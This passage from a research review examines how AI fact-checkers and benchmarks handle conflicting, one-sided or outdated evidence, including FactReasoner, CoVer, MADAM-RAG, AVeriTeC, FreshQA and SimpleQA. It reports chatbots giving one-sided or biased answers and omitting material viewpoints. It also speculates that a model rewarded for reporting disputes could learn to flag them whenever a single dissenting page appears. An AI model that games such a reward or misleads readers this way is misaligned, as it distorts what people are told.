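| FactReasoner, each claim with all pages | 83 | 83 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| FactReasoner, all pages and links between pages | 83 | 83 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

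The full system is clearly better than any of the prompts when it uses Wikipedia pages. With Google results, its lead in F1 shrinks to a point or two, and its precision is further from the human figure than any prompt's. It accepted about 24 claims per biography, while the raters accepted 20, though some of the extra claims may be true but missing from Wikipedia.

FactReasoner's improvement on Wikipedia came from comparing each claim with every page retrieved for the whole answer, and apparently not from the probabilities. A page found for a claim about someone's birthplace, for example, could also confirm their profession. When FactReasoner used only the pages retrieved for each claim, as the prompts did, it scored 71, about the same as they did. A prompt could also compare each claim with every page if given all the pages.

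Links between pages made no difference either, because most of them were between pages that agreed, so the test contained little of the conflict that the links are meant to handle. With Wikipedia pages, the system found about two contradicted claims per biography. The test is strong evidence that a checker should use all the pages it has, but weak evidence about how to weigh pages that disagree. Marinescu and colleagues first wrote that FactReasoner "improves considerably over" prompt-based checkers, but in the abstract of the version they published in November 2025, they wrote that it "often outperforms" them.

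FactReasoner's results depend more on how the language model judges each pair of texts than on how the program combines those judgments. When a smaller, specialised model judged the pairs, FactReasoner found 16 contradicted claims per biography, and its F1 fell from 83 to 53. The number p is only the probability that the language model gave to the word "entailment" or "contradiction", so if the model is habitually overconfident, the program will be too.

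Pairwise comparison takes many more model calls. For a biography with 31 claims and up to three pages per claim, a prompt-based checker makes 31 calls to the judging model. Comparing every claim with every page takes up to 2,883 calls, and comparing the pages with each other takes up to 8,649 more, though removing duplicates lowers both numbers.

Marinescu and colleagues also propose scoring a whole answer by averaging −P log P over its claims, and interpret values near zero as more truthful. But −P log P is zero when a claim is certainly true and also approaches zero as P does, so an answer made up entirely of claims that are certainly false would score as well as a perfect one. Averaging the probabilities would avoid this.

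### Adding up the quality of each piece of evidence

Zhang and colleagues use simpler arithmetic in CoVer, their system for checking social media posts. A language model reads up to ten pieces of evidence separately and labels each as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. It also gives each piece four scores between 0 and 1. Directness is how far the piece addresses the claim's main point, and alignment is whether it concerns the same person, time, place and numbers. Reliability reflects signs of trustworthiness, such as the source's authority, and informativeness is low for a headline or a piece that merely repeats a rumour. The quality q of a piece is the average of the four. The program then compares two sums,

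support = sum of q over the supporting pieces,
refutation = sum of q over the refuting pieces,

and the larger sum wins. A tie counts as a refutation. The program discards low-quality pieces on the winning side and asks the model whether the rest entail the claim. If the answer is yes, another call checks that the supporting pieces establish the main point directly. A post that fails either check counts as refuted.

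In the example of the post about a study that supposedly links COVID-19 vaccines to excess deaths, a headline that repeats the claim might score 0.55 and a correction from the journal 0.9, so the correction outweighs the headline. If the search also finds a second site with the same headline, support for the claim rises to 1.1 and outweighs the correction. Zhang and colleagues warn that counting frequency is dangerous because false stories spread faster than corrections, but their sums also grow with every repetition. The later checks may catch the error, since they look for evidence that merely quotes a rumour.

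To test the system, Zhang and colleagues built the ContraNote dataset from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. They started with almost 2.3 million notes written between June 2021 and May 2026, and kept posts that some notes called misleading and others defended. A post counts as refuted if users rated at least one of the notes calling it misleading helpful. It counts as supported if users rated all of those notes unhelpful and most of its notes defend it. This gave 27,445 refuted posts and 6,241 supported ones.

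According to the paper, CoVer judged 86.0% of these posts correctly. But 27,445 of the 33,686 posts are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 81.5%. CoVer recognised 97.6% of the refuted posts but only 31.4% of the supported ones, as one might expect from a system that treats ties, doubtful evidence and failed checks as refutations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 64.5%, compared with 50% for a program that always answered "refuted". The method of Ge and colleagues, which shows a model descriptions of the sources, had a lower accuracy of 82.8% but a higher balanced accuracy of 76.1%. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. It would have been if the test had covered all 33,686 posts, so the test must have used far fewer.

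Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a program could get the labels directly from the users' ratings. Their rule answers "refuted" only if some note is rated helpful and calls the post misleading. It scored 81.5% on accuracy and 50 on balanced accuracy, the same as always answering "refuted", and they conclude that such a shortcut doesn't work. This is puzzling, because the rule repeats the definition they used to label the posts, so it should have been almost perfect if it had access to the ratings. The result therefore can't show whether the labels leaked into the evidence.

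CoVer did better on the conflicting claims that Ge and colleagues had collected. Its accuracy on the 611 claims was 89.4%, compared with 79.5% for always answering "no". Its macro-F1 was 83.1, against 74.2 for the best competing method in the main comparison. All the methods used GPT-4o and had the same evidence. When the researchers removed the step that scores and adds up the evidence, CoVer's accuracy fell to 81.1%. This is the best evidence that explicit weighing helps with real conflicts, although it comes from one set of claims and an older model.

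CoVer also uses more than five model calls per claim on average. On ContraNote, Zhang and colleagues gave the rival methods the same number of calls and took each method's majority verdict. Ge and colleagues' method then reached 85.5% accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 66.0, about level with CoVer. Some of CoVer's apparent benefit on ContraNote may therefore come from asking a model several times.

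### Letting models argue about the pages

Language models can also weigh evidence in words. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, a system that answers questions rather than checking claims. It gives each retrieved document to a separate copy of the same model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, summarises the answers and explains which seem reliable. The agents read this summary and may change or defend their answers. After three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer, the aggregator writes the final reply.

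Separating the documents should keep a common answer from displacing a rare one. When someone asks for the year Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for a professor with the same name. Both are right, so the reply should include both, but it should leave out 1998 if a third document wrongly gives that year for the basketball player.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called RAMDocs to test this. It has 500 questions, each with one to three right answers, and the number of documents varies between answers. They added up to two documents with false information and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones for each question. Each question has about 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a right answer. A reply is correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the false ones.

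With Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG answered 34.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.6% when the same model read all the documents in one prompt, a difference of nine questions. The gains were larger with two other models, at 3 and 5.8 points. They were larger still on an existing test with subtly altered documents and one right answer per question, where the Llama version rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. Debate therefore helps to reject a false document, but no model reached 35% when several right answers and false ones appeared together.

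The researchers then took 200 questions that each had two right answers, supplied one document for each answer, and added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. The accuracy of the single prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG remained more accurate, but its accuracy also dropped. Debate alone probably could not have prevented this. Wang and colleagues made the false documents by replacing the right answer in a real document with a similar wrong one, so nothing else in the text reveals the error. An agent can only compare its document with the others and with the model's own knowledge. When most of the documents repeat the same false answer, both the number of documents and the arguments support it. False pages found in practice may contain more clues, such as an unlikely source or a missing date, so the test may be harder than ordinary checking in this respect.

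### Searching for the opposite claim

All these methods weigh only the pages the search returned, and a search in the claim's own words favours pages that repeat it. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) try to balance the evidence by searching Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google twice each, once for the claim and once for its negation. Their program selects the sentences most similar to each version, merges the two sets, and gives a language model the best of them along with the original claim.

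A language model wrote the negations, and the paper's two examples show that writing good ones is hard. The model turned "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine". Both statements could be true, so evidence for the second is not evidence against the first. It also turned the claim that 5% of perinatal deaths are due to low birth weight into the claim that 95% are not, which means the same thing. A search for evidence against the 5% claim should look for pages giving other figures, such as 10% or 20%, but rewording the claim doesn't identify which figures to search for.

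The way the program merges the results may also undo some of the benefit. As written, the formula keeps sentences that only one search found and drops those that both found, although a sentence relevant to both versions might be the best evidence. Biswas and Uzuner describe the step as removing duplicates, so their program may keep one copy. The program then ranks the remaining sentences by similarity to the original claim, which favours the claim's wording again.

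Biswas and Uzuner compared the two kinds of search on four sets of claims, with five language models and three sources, for a total of 60 comparisons. Adding the negated claim improved accuracy in 44 of them, reduced it in 15 and made no difference in one. With Google, it helped in 18 of 20 comparisons, by 1.7 percentage points on average. The largest gain with Google was from 55.0% to 60.7%, on a set of scientific claims. The largest loss, from 43.0% to 23.0%, may be an error in the paper, because the same four scores appear in the row for another set of claims. Overall, the second search seems to help slightly. It might help more with proper negations, or with a neutral question instead, but Biswas and Uzuner didn't test either.

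The study also tested whether combining evidence from Google, Wikipedia and PubMed is better than using one source. On one set of political and social claims, the largest model's score rose from 44.4% with Google alone to 57.4% with all three. On another set of political claims, all five models scored 9 to 12 points lower with the combined evidence than with Google alone. Wikipedia and PubMed had little relevant information on those claims, but the program still gave the model their best sentences. Adding evidence helps only if the checker can give irrelevant pages almost no weight.

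### Who sets the weights, and who knows the truth

Adding up the weights of all the evidence makes the best possible use of the sources' votes if the sources are independent and the accuracies assigned to them are right. In practice, researchers choose most of these numbers. In FactReasoner's example with two pages, the claim passes if the contradicting page's prior is below about 0.84 and fails if it is above. Nobody can say from first principles whether an entertainment site deserves a prior of 0.8 or 0.9, and the usual credibility ratings are too coarse to settle it. A probability of 0.32 seems more exact than a verdict of "not supported", but the extra precision comes largely from the system's assumptions.

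Zhang and colleagues varied the weights of their four quality scores and found that macro-F1 changed by at most 1.3 points on any dataset. Equal weights did as well as any others, so the exact weights seem unimportant. The rule for ties mattered more. Counting ties as support raised performance by 4.2 points on one set of conflicting claims and lowered it by 2.2 on the task of choosing between competing notes. Researchers can tune such a rule on test data, but they would need to know how often true and false claims will occur in use.

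Testing the weights requires correct answers, and people often have to weigh evidence to produce those too. The ContraNote labels come from users' ratings and the algorithm that X uses to combine them. Three trained annotators judged 500 of the posts, and their majority verdict matched the label for 94.2% of them. But they worked from the same notes and the sources those notes cite. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may share cultural or political assumptions with the note writers, and that organised groups can manipulate the ratings. In about a third of the cases they examined by hand, note writers disagreed about whether the post needed a correction at all, for example because it was satire. A "supported" label on a satirical post doesn't mean that its claim is true.

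Evaluation is more circular when a system helps to create its own test. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses FactReasoner to find false claims in an answer, then has a language model rewrite the answer using the evidence against them. The paper's dataset of 17,522 questions and answers includes corrections produced by this system. The paper also uses FactReasoner, with Google results, to measure the factual precision of corrections. If FactReasoner relies on an inaccurate page, the system may change a true claim to match it, and the score will go up.

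Truth discovery has the same weakness, because it scores a source's accuracy by its agreement with the weighted claims of the other sources, without checking any of them against the facts. If most websites still give the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage as 37, the first site to correctly change its figure to 38 will get a lower accuracy score, and its next correction will count for less.

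## Reporting the disagreement instead of settling it

A checker that weighs the evidence still accepts or rejects the claim in the end, and on some questions neither verdict is fair. Small studies have found that fasting helps people with diabetes, while some health advice warns them against it, so a plain "yes" or "no" would mislead readers. People who hold the fifth view consider a flat answer to a contested question a fault, even when a good source backs it. They want the rater to judge whether the answer presents the dispute fairly.

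Checking whether an answer reports a disagreement requires judging the whole answer instead of its separate claims, because a missing viewpoint isn't a claim. Suppose an answer makes three statements about the benefits of fasting, each with a sound source, but omits a warning it should have included. Its factual precision is 3/3, and a checker that splits the answer into claims won't detect the omission.

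### Which disagreements an answer should report

Cattan and colleagues don't want answers to report every disagreement between search results. The response they expect depends on why the results differ.

| Type of conflict | Expected response | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | A direct answer without hedging | Treating a page that praises Californian peaches as a rival to pages that trace peaches to China |
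| Complementary information | Combine the partial answers without framing them as a debate | Naming only the Saudi airport as the world's biggest |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Describe the debate and summarise the sides neutrally | Explaining only where the Chicago-style hot dog began, when historians dispute the origin of hot dogs |
| Outdated information | Give the newest figure, and perhaps older ones marked as older | Presenting two old counts of visitors to the International Space Station as rival figures |
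| Misinformation | Ignore the false page | Adding May 30 to the correct premiere date of *Prison Break* |

An answer should report a dispute in only one of these situations. Doing so in the others is a mistake, so a rater has to work out why the sources differ before judging the answer.

Cattan and colleagues faced the same task when they labelled their 458 queries. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently read the results for each query and chose a type. They then discussed the queries they disagreed on, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. To make the reading easier, the annotators also saw a short answer that a Gemini model had written from each result, and were told to disregard it if it seemed invented. The researchers don't report how often the two annotators agreed before their discussion.

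The annotators found no conflict for 161 queries, complementary information for 115, conflicting opinions or research for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for only five. These figures don't show how common disputes are in ordinary searches, because the researchers took the queries from collections that tend to produce conflicts.

### How a model answers contested questions

Cattan and colleagues had several models answer the queries, and a language model judged whether each answer had the right form for its type of conflict. The judge saw the expected response along with a few good and bad examples. On 100 answers that people had also judged, it was right 89% of the time.

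The table shows the share of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, that the judge accepted. In the plain version, the model received only the query and the search results. In the next, it first named the type of conflict, then answered with that type in its prompt. In the last, the researchers told it which type the annotators had chosen.

| Type of conflict | Plain prompt | Model names the type first | Model is told the type |
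|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

With the plain prompt, the model did far worse on contested questions than on any others. It improved more on them than on other questions when it had to think about the conflict first, and when it knew the type of conflict. The model could evidently write a balanced answer but often didn't notice that the question called for one. In a sample of failures the researchers read, answers to contested questions either gave only one side or gave several with a strong bias towards one.

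Checking the answers claim by claim would have missed most of these problems. With the plain prompt, the search results supported 96% of the factual sentences in the model's answers, but only 68% of the answers had the right form.

However, on queries where the sources agreed, the model did slightly worse when it had to name the type of conflict before answering. The usual fault in these answers was hedging, where the model expressed doubt or gave several possible answers when one was enough.

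The figures for the last version may be somewhat too high. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and its prompt described the conflict type. A model also given a description of the type may have satisfied that judge more easily.

### A label for mixed evidence

Checkers that judge single claims can also decline to take a side, if their labels allow it. Many have only "not enough evidence" for this, which groups a well-researched dispute with a question nobody has studied. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Its dataset has 4,568 claims examined by 50 fact-checking organisations, and each claim comes with questions and answers that set out the evidence.

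The label applies when sources legitimately disagree, for example because they interpret an event differently, and when a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out important context. In a real dispute the evidence is mixed, but the full evidence on a cherry-picked claim may be clear. A one-sided answer can have either problem, and readers can't tell which from the label.

To label each claim, one annotator collected evidence and proposed a verdict, and another gave a verdict from that evidence alone. If their verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. If the verdicts still differed, the researchers discarded the claim. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it may also have removed some of the most contested claims.

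Other annotators later repeated the work on 100 claims. Across all four labels, their chance-corrected agreement with the original verdicts was 0.619 on a measure suited to unevenly distributed labels and 0.503 on the more common Fleiss' kappa. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that the dataset has no separate agreement figure for each label, so the reliability of the conflict label is unknown. Only about 6.5% of the claims have this label, so a typical sample of 100 would contain six or seven, too few for a useful estimate.

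### How well checkers recognise conflict

The earliest systems rarely got the conflict label right. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested a simple checker with evidence that their annotators had collected. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 for refuted claims, 0.59 for "not enough evidence", 0.48 for supported claims and 0.15 for conflicting evidence. The checker chose the conflict label whenever it classified one piece of evidence as supporting the claim and another as refuting it. Only 10% of these conflict labels were correct. The errors often occurred because the checker had misclassified added context as a refutation.

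In a 2025 shared task, teams labelled AVeriTeC claims using evidence from the web. They had to use open models and spend less than a minute on each claim. A correct verdict counted only if the system's evidence matched the annotators' well enough, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). The winner scored 0.33 and the organisers' baseline 0.20, according to the leaderboard in the winning team's paper, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025).

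Each score covers all four labels together, so it doesn't show how well a system recognised conflict. A system could score well without ever using the conflict label, because 6.3% of claims in the original test set have it and ignoring it would lower accuracy by at most 6.3 percentage points.

Xu tested four recent models from three developers on 150 claims whose correct answer was the conflict label. He gave them the annotators' evidence, so a poor search couldn't explain their mistakes. The models still answered "supports" or "refutes" for between 21% and 48% of the claims, with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, at 29%. The prompt strongly favoured the conflict label. It listed four situations that call for it, told the models not to turn a conflict into a refutation, and included three worked examples. When Xu used a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, the models took a side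 on 59% to 64% of the claims.

A panel of three older models, voting by majority, correctly labeled 77% of the conflicting claims and 69% of the claims with "not enough evidence". It took a side on 19% of the first group and 17% of the second, although the second group had only 35 claims. The models seem prone to giving a verdict when they should withhold one, whether the evidence conflicts or is insufficient.

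Xu also asked the models, in a separate conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two models gave replies that met his conditions for a valid test. They said yes in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly taken a side, so they often recognised the conflict but didn't act on it.

Training can make a checker better at recognizing conflicting evidence. *OpenFC* (2026) describes a checker trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its F1 for the conflict label rose from 33 to 76 out of 100 on the QuanTemp++ claims, and it improved on all four AVeriTeC labels. Conflict remained difficult on a third set of claims, ClaimPlus, so the skill may not transfer well to new kinds of claims.

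### Reports without a verdict

*Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes a shared evaluation of systems that help people judge online news. Each system received 30 articles on controversial issues or subjects that readers might want to look into. For each one, it wrote a report of up to 250 words with the background readers need to decide for themselves how far to trust the article. The report wasn't supposed to call the article true or false.

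Three assessors independently researched each article, sometimes for several hours. They listed questions that a good report should answer, with short answers and references. One assessor then merged the lists into at most ten questions and gave each a weight. A question counts for 4 points if readers have to know the answer, 2 if it is good to know and 1 if it is nice to know. Each short answer gets a mark m, which is 1 if the report supports it, 0.5 if the report supports it partially, and 0 otherwise. The report's score is

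sum of (m × weight of the question / number of short answers to it) / sum of all weights.

The assessors' instructions include an example about an opinion piece in which Steve Milloy argued that the media had wrongly blamed Canadian wildfires on climate change. One question that readers have to know the answer to is who Milloy is. The sample list gives three short answers: he founded a blog called JunkScience.com, has long-standing financial ties to oil companies, and denies the scientific consensus on climate change. A one-sentence report that mentions only his rejection of the consensus earns 4/3 points. The weights of the ten sample questions add up to 28, so the report's score is 4/3 divided by 28, or about 0.05.

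A second score counts the short answers that a report contradicts. The best of the 28 submissions scored 0.23 for support, and none scored above 0.025 for contradiction. Support scores were bound to be well below 1 because the reports were short and could cite only a fixed collection of web pages, while the assessors could search the whole web. The organisers still conclude that the systems' main weakness was choosing what to cover, not getting facts wrong. This is plausible, but the contradiction score catches only errors about facts on the assessors' lists.

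Although the method leaves out the verdict, the assessors still had to decide which claims to accept and which sources to trust. The instructions call for neutral questions, such as what scientists say about the cause of climate change instead of why the article is wrong about it. But the answers in the Milloy example include statements that climate change leads to longer fire seasons and that Canada has had fewer fires but a larger burned area. In another example, two of the three answers about a news site come from Media Bias/Fact Check.

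The score also doesn't reflect how much space a report gives each side. A report that gave 200 words to Milloy's argument and 50 to the research could earn as many points as one that did the opposite, as long as both covered the same short answers.

### What broadcasters count as a missing viewpoint

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), written on behalf of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, sets out criteria for answers to news questions. The criteria are based on a study in which 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June and July 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers.

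An answer fails the criterion for viewpoints if it leaves out a relevant opinion in a way that misleads readers or makes the answer less than impartial. For example, Copilot used an article about a radio debate but reported only one side's view. Including both sides isn't always enough. When a Swedish broadcaster asked why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity gave claims from both sides of the war without making clear who had made them. Copilot also presented as fact the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs, though several economists had refuted it.

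The answer should back each key claim with a relevant, current source that contains the claim and is easy to open. It should also tell readers if a source has a stake in the subject. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. An evaluator from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF objected that the answer didn't mention the two constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. A checker could confirm every date in such an answer and still miss the omission.

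The DRAGUN assessors decide which points matter before they read any reports. The broadcasters' criteria leave evaluators to decide which missing views matter as they read the answer, which takes less work but might well lead them to disagree. Yezza and colleagues give definitions and examples but set no threshold for how important a view must be before its absence counts as a fault.

### The danger of false balance

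An answer can also overstate disagreement. False balance presents a fringe opinion and a well-supported one as equals, which makes a settled question look open. An answer about Canada's wildfires could quote both Milloy and climate researchers accurately, give them equal space, and still mislead readers about what scientists think. Yezza and colleagues group this fault with missing viewpoints because the answer fails to show how strong each side is.

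A serious objection to rewarding answers for reporting disputes is that checkers find disputes too easily. Nine out of ten conflict labels from the first AVeriTeC checker were wrong. In a study by Ge and colleagues, people confirmed fewer than half of the conflicts GPT-4 flagged. A model rewarded for reporting disputes could learn to report one whenever a search returns a single dissenting page.

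Even human labels may overstate disagreement. One AVeriTeC claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting, so Xu counts his panel's answer of "refutes" as an error. One could defend the panel, because most people would take the claim to be about ordinary wearers, for whom it is false. Calling the question disputed would probably mislead more people than rejecting the claim and adding a note about lung disease.

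Cattan and colleagues' benchmark can't show how often models give false claims this kind of standing. It has only five queries with misinformation, and the reported scores combine them with the 62 queries about outdated information.

One reply is to weight the sides by expert consensus. The answer then states what most experts think and either presents dissent as a minority opinion or leaves it out. Google's manual for search raters follows a similar principle for health pages. Weighting by consensus works well for climate change, where a rater can easily find out what most scientists think. It helps less when experts are divided or haven't yet studied the question properly, which is when reporting a dispute matters most. Raters without training in a field may also struggle to tell a real division among experts from a few loud dissenters.

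Wikipedia has a more detailed rule, called due weight. Its editors should describe the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. A view's popularity with the public or with the editors doesn't count. Editors can leave out the views of a tiny minority, except in articles about those views. The article on the Earth doesn't present a flat Earth as a rival theory. If reliable sources are evenly divided, an article can give two views similar space, so the rule works even without a consensus.

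A rater could apply due weight to a chatbot's answer, but ten search results are a poor measure of a view's prominence, since the wording of the query and copied stories can both distort them. The rater also has to know which sources are reliable before counting any of them. To report a dispute fairly, someone therefore has to decide which sources to believe and how strongly the evidence favours each side, just as they would to settle it. But a fair report tells readers about the balance of evidence instead of only the winning side.

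### Rating a one-sided answer about fasting

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether fasting helps people with diabetes, and it answers, "Yes. Current evidence suggests that intermittent fasting is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes." It links to a page with the same statement. Its search also returned a page about small studies that found weight loss and a lower need for insulin in people with either type of diabetes, and a page that advises people with diabetes against fasting.

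A rater judging attribution would mark the second sentence as supported, and a checker using the any-support rule would accept it. The "yes" is more doubtful because the question is about diabetes in general and the cited page covers only type 2. A checker that rejects any contradicted claim might reject the second sentence because of the warning, but the warning doesn't strictly contradict it. A treatment can work and still be too risky for many patients. The lower need for insulin could even be part of the risk, since someone who fasts without adjusting their dose may develop dangerously low blood sugar.

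Raters might therefore disagree about whether the pages conflict or complement each other, but they can judge the answer without settling this. The answer should have combined the pages if they are complementary, or summarised both sides if they conflict, and it did neither. In both cases, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" is the AVeriTeC label that fits best, and the answer omits a material viewpoint under the broadcasters' criteria.

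The rater should label the sentence about type 2 diabetes "supported" and the answer as a whole "one-sided". Using only "supported" would hide the fact that the answer omits the warning, and using only "refuted" would be wrong because none of the pages shows that fasting doesn't work. A better answer would report the benefits found in small studies and say that some sources call fasting an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes while others advise people with diabetes against it.

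The rater will find it harder to decide how much space the warning deserves, because three passages can't show what most specialists think. If the main medical bodies agreed, a good answer would begin with their advice and treat the other views as exceptions. The chatbot's answer would be acceptable only if the warning were false or out of date, and the passages are undated.

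## The date at which a claim must be true

Without dates on the passages about fasting, a rater can't tell whether the warning is older or newer than the favourable studies. Dates matter even more for claims whose truth changes over time, such as "37 countries recognise same-sex marriage". A rater can't reach a fixed verdict on such a claim until someone settles its as-of date, the date on which it has to be true.

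### Three figures and three dates

In the search by Cattan and colleagues that returned 37, 38 and 35 countries, the page with 37 gave its figure as current, and the page with 35 added three countries (Andorra, Estonia and Greece) to a count of 32 by 2022. A page supports each figure, so the any-support rule would accept all three and the no-contradiction rule would reject them.

Cattan and colleagues attribute the differences to the ages of the pages. The claim is about the number of countries on a particular day, but a page is evidence only about the number on the day its facts describe. If no country reverses its law, the number never falls. A page that gives 38 then refutes the claim of 37 for the day its facts describe and every later day. A page with facts from before the claim's date can give 35 without refuting it, because the number may have risen since. A rater can also use this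 to put undated pages in order, since the higher figure must be the later one.

The reasoning works only if the pages count the same thing. One page might count a country when its parliament passes the law and another only when the first couples marry, so 37 and 38 could both be right on the same day.

Suppose the pages differ only in age. Someone wrote the test question when there were 35 countries, a chatbot answered it when there were 37, and a rater is checking the answer now that there are 38.

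| Claim in the answer | As of the question (35 countries) | As of the answer (37 countries) | As of the check (38 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "35 countries" | true | false | false |
| "37 countries" | false | true | false |
| "38 countries" | false | false | true |

Each answer is right on only one of the three dates. In an ordinary conversation, the question and the answer are seconds apart, so their dates are effectively the same and only the rater's delay matters.

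The date of the answer is the fairest one for grading a model, because the model can't know about laws that parliaments pass later. Using that date also prevents a model from getting credit by luck. If a chatbot wrote "38" when 37 countries recognised same-sex marriage, it made a mistake, even if a rater who checks today would find pages that support the answer. The date of the check is right for other tasks, such as deciding whether an old answer can stay on a website. The date of the question seldom matters unless the question contains a date, as in "How many countries recognised same-sex marriage in 2022?"

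Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 label pages as supporting or rejecting a claim as of the claim's date. The prompts gave that date and told the model to "disregard post-claim events", but they gave no date for the page, so GPT-4 had to work out from the text whether it described something later. The instruction is also easy to apply too broadly. An official inquiry may publish its findings a year after a claim and still be the best evidence of what was true on the day, because the events it describes had already happened.

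If a chatbot includes the date in a claim, the rater doesn't have to choose the date at which it must be true. One sample answer that Cattan and colleagues approved of puts the number of people who have visited the International Space Station at 279 as of March 2024, 258 as of May 2022 and 244 as of September 2021. These claims don't conflict, and none will become false later.

### What a page's date measures

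A page has at least three dates, and a checker that prefers the newest page for an undated claim can be misled by any of them.

The publication date shows when a page first appeared. An article from 2026 might still give 35 countries because its writer copied the figure from a 2024 article. If a page's owner keeps it up to date, it may have an old publication date but the latest figure.

A page's "last updated" date can easily change when its facts have not. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that most updates to web pages are minor. Correcting a typo resets the date, and site owners sometimes reset it deliberately to rise in search results.

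Language models also respond to these stamps. Fang and colleagues had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then put an invented publication date in front of every passage, starting with 1926 for the top one and adding a year for each place down the ranking, to 2025 for the last. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date in the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries. Since the dates were one year apart, the largest shift means that the new top ten came from about five places further down the original ranking on average.

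This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made the top of the list newer, whether or not a model used the dates. Fang and colleagues also ran a more direct test on pairs of passages that human judges had found equally relevant. They dated the passage a model preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025, and the models changed their choice up to 25% of the time on average. Invented dates therefore seem to affect models' choices, though the models tested are now old and the larger ones were less affected by dates in the ranking test.

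A rater needs the date that a page's facts describe, but many pages leave it out or replace it with a word like "currently". Even when a page gives this date, the rater doesn't know how long the facts stayed true. A medical recommendation from 2015 may still be in force, while one from 2024 may already have been replaced.

### Ten years, one week or no change at all

People who build tests of chatbots have to choose the date at which the answer to each question must be true. Three well-known tests handle this in very different ways.

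The most lenient rule is the ten-year rule given in 2021 to the contractors who compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit replies. Their instructions listed Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden as valid answers to the question of who is president of the United States. Nakano and colleagues kept the instructions short so that the contractors would judge more like ordinary users.

The questions and replies had accumulated on Reddit over several years, so it was sensible to keep a reply from losing to a newer answer just because the world had changed. But the rule accepts all three marriage counts, so it can't distinguish a model that keeps up with events from one that doesn't. It also removes one of the main advantages of a system that searches the web. In medicine, it could accept treatment advice that doctors abandoned nine years ago.

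By contrast, FreshQA changes its reference answers whenever the facts change. *FreshLLMs* (2023), the paper that introduced this test, sorts its questions by how quickly the answers change. Some answers almost never change. Others change over several years, such as the number of vehicle models Tesla offers, or within a year, such as the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award. The last group of questions has false premises, which the response should correct.

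On its GitHub page, FreshLLMs promises to update the FreshQA answers every week or on request, and asks readers to report any it has missed. If a fact changes once a year and the correction comes half a week late on average, the reference answer is wrong about 1% of the time. The answers need updating for as long as the benchmark is in use, and scores are hard to compare because two models tested six months apart are graded against different answer keys. Anyone reporting a FreshQA score therefore needs to give the version.

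The third approach is to avoid facts that change. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions built at OpenAI and limited to those whose answers should stay the same. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* has to name the season, because new episodes could change the answer. The researchers also required every question to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that they could compare models with different training dates fairly. A second person answered each question independently and judged whether its answer would last.

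The test needs little maintenance because it leaves out facts that change, but outdated sources do the most damage to claims about those facts. Adding "as of 2023" to a question would have let the researchers include changing facts without later updates, but they didn't allow this because they thought it would make the test contrived.

Fixing the as-of date removes disagreements caused by outdated sources, but not those caused by errors. The date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve can't change, but history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for it. When another team made *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a smaller, cleaner version of SimpleQA, two steps for reconciling conflicting sources cut the number of questions from 1,218 to 1,073.

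Many tests have no rule about the date and keep their original answers. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions whose answers can change from five popular tests published from 2017 to 2023, and compared the answer keys with current answers found on the web. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of these answers in the keys no longer matched, depending on the test. One key still had China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. Across eight models, 8% to 24% of the answers to these questions were up to date but counted as wrong. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to prefer outdated answers.

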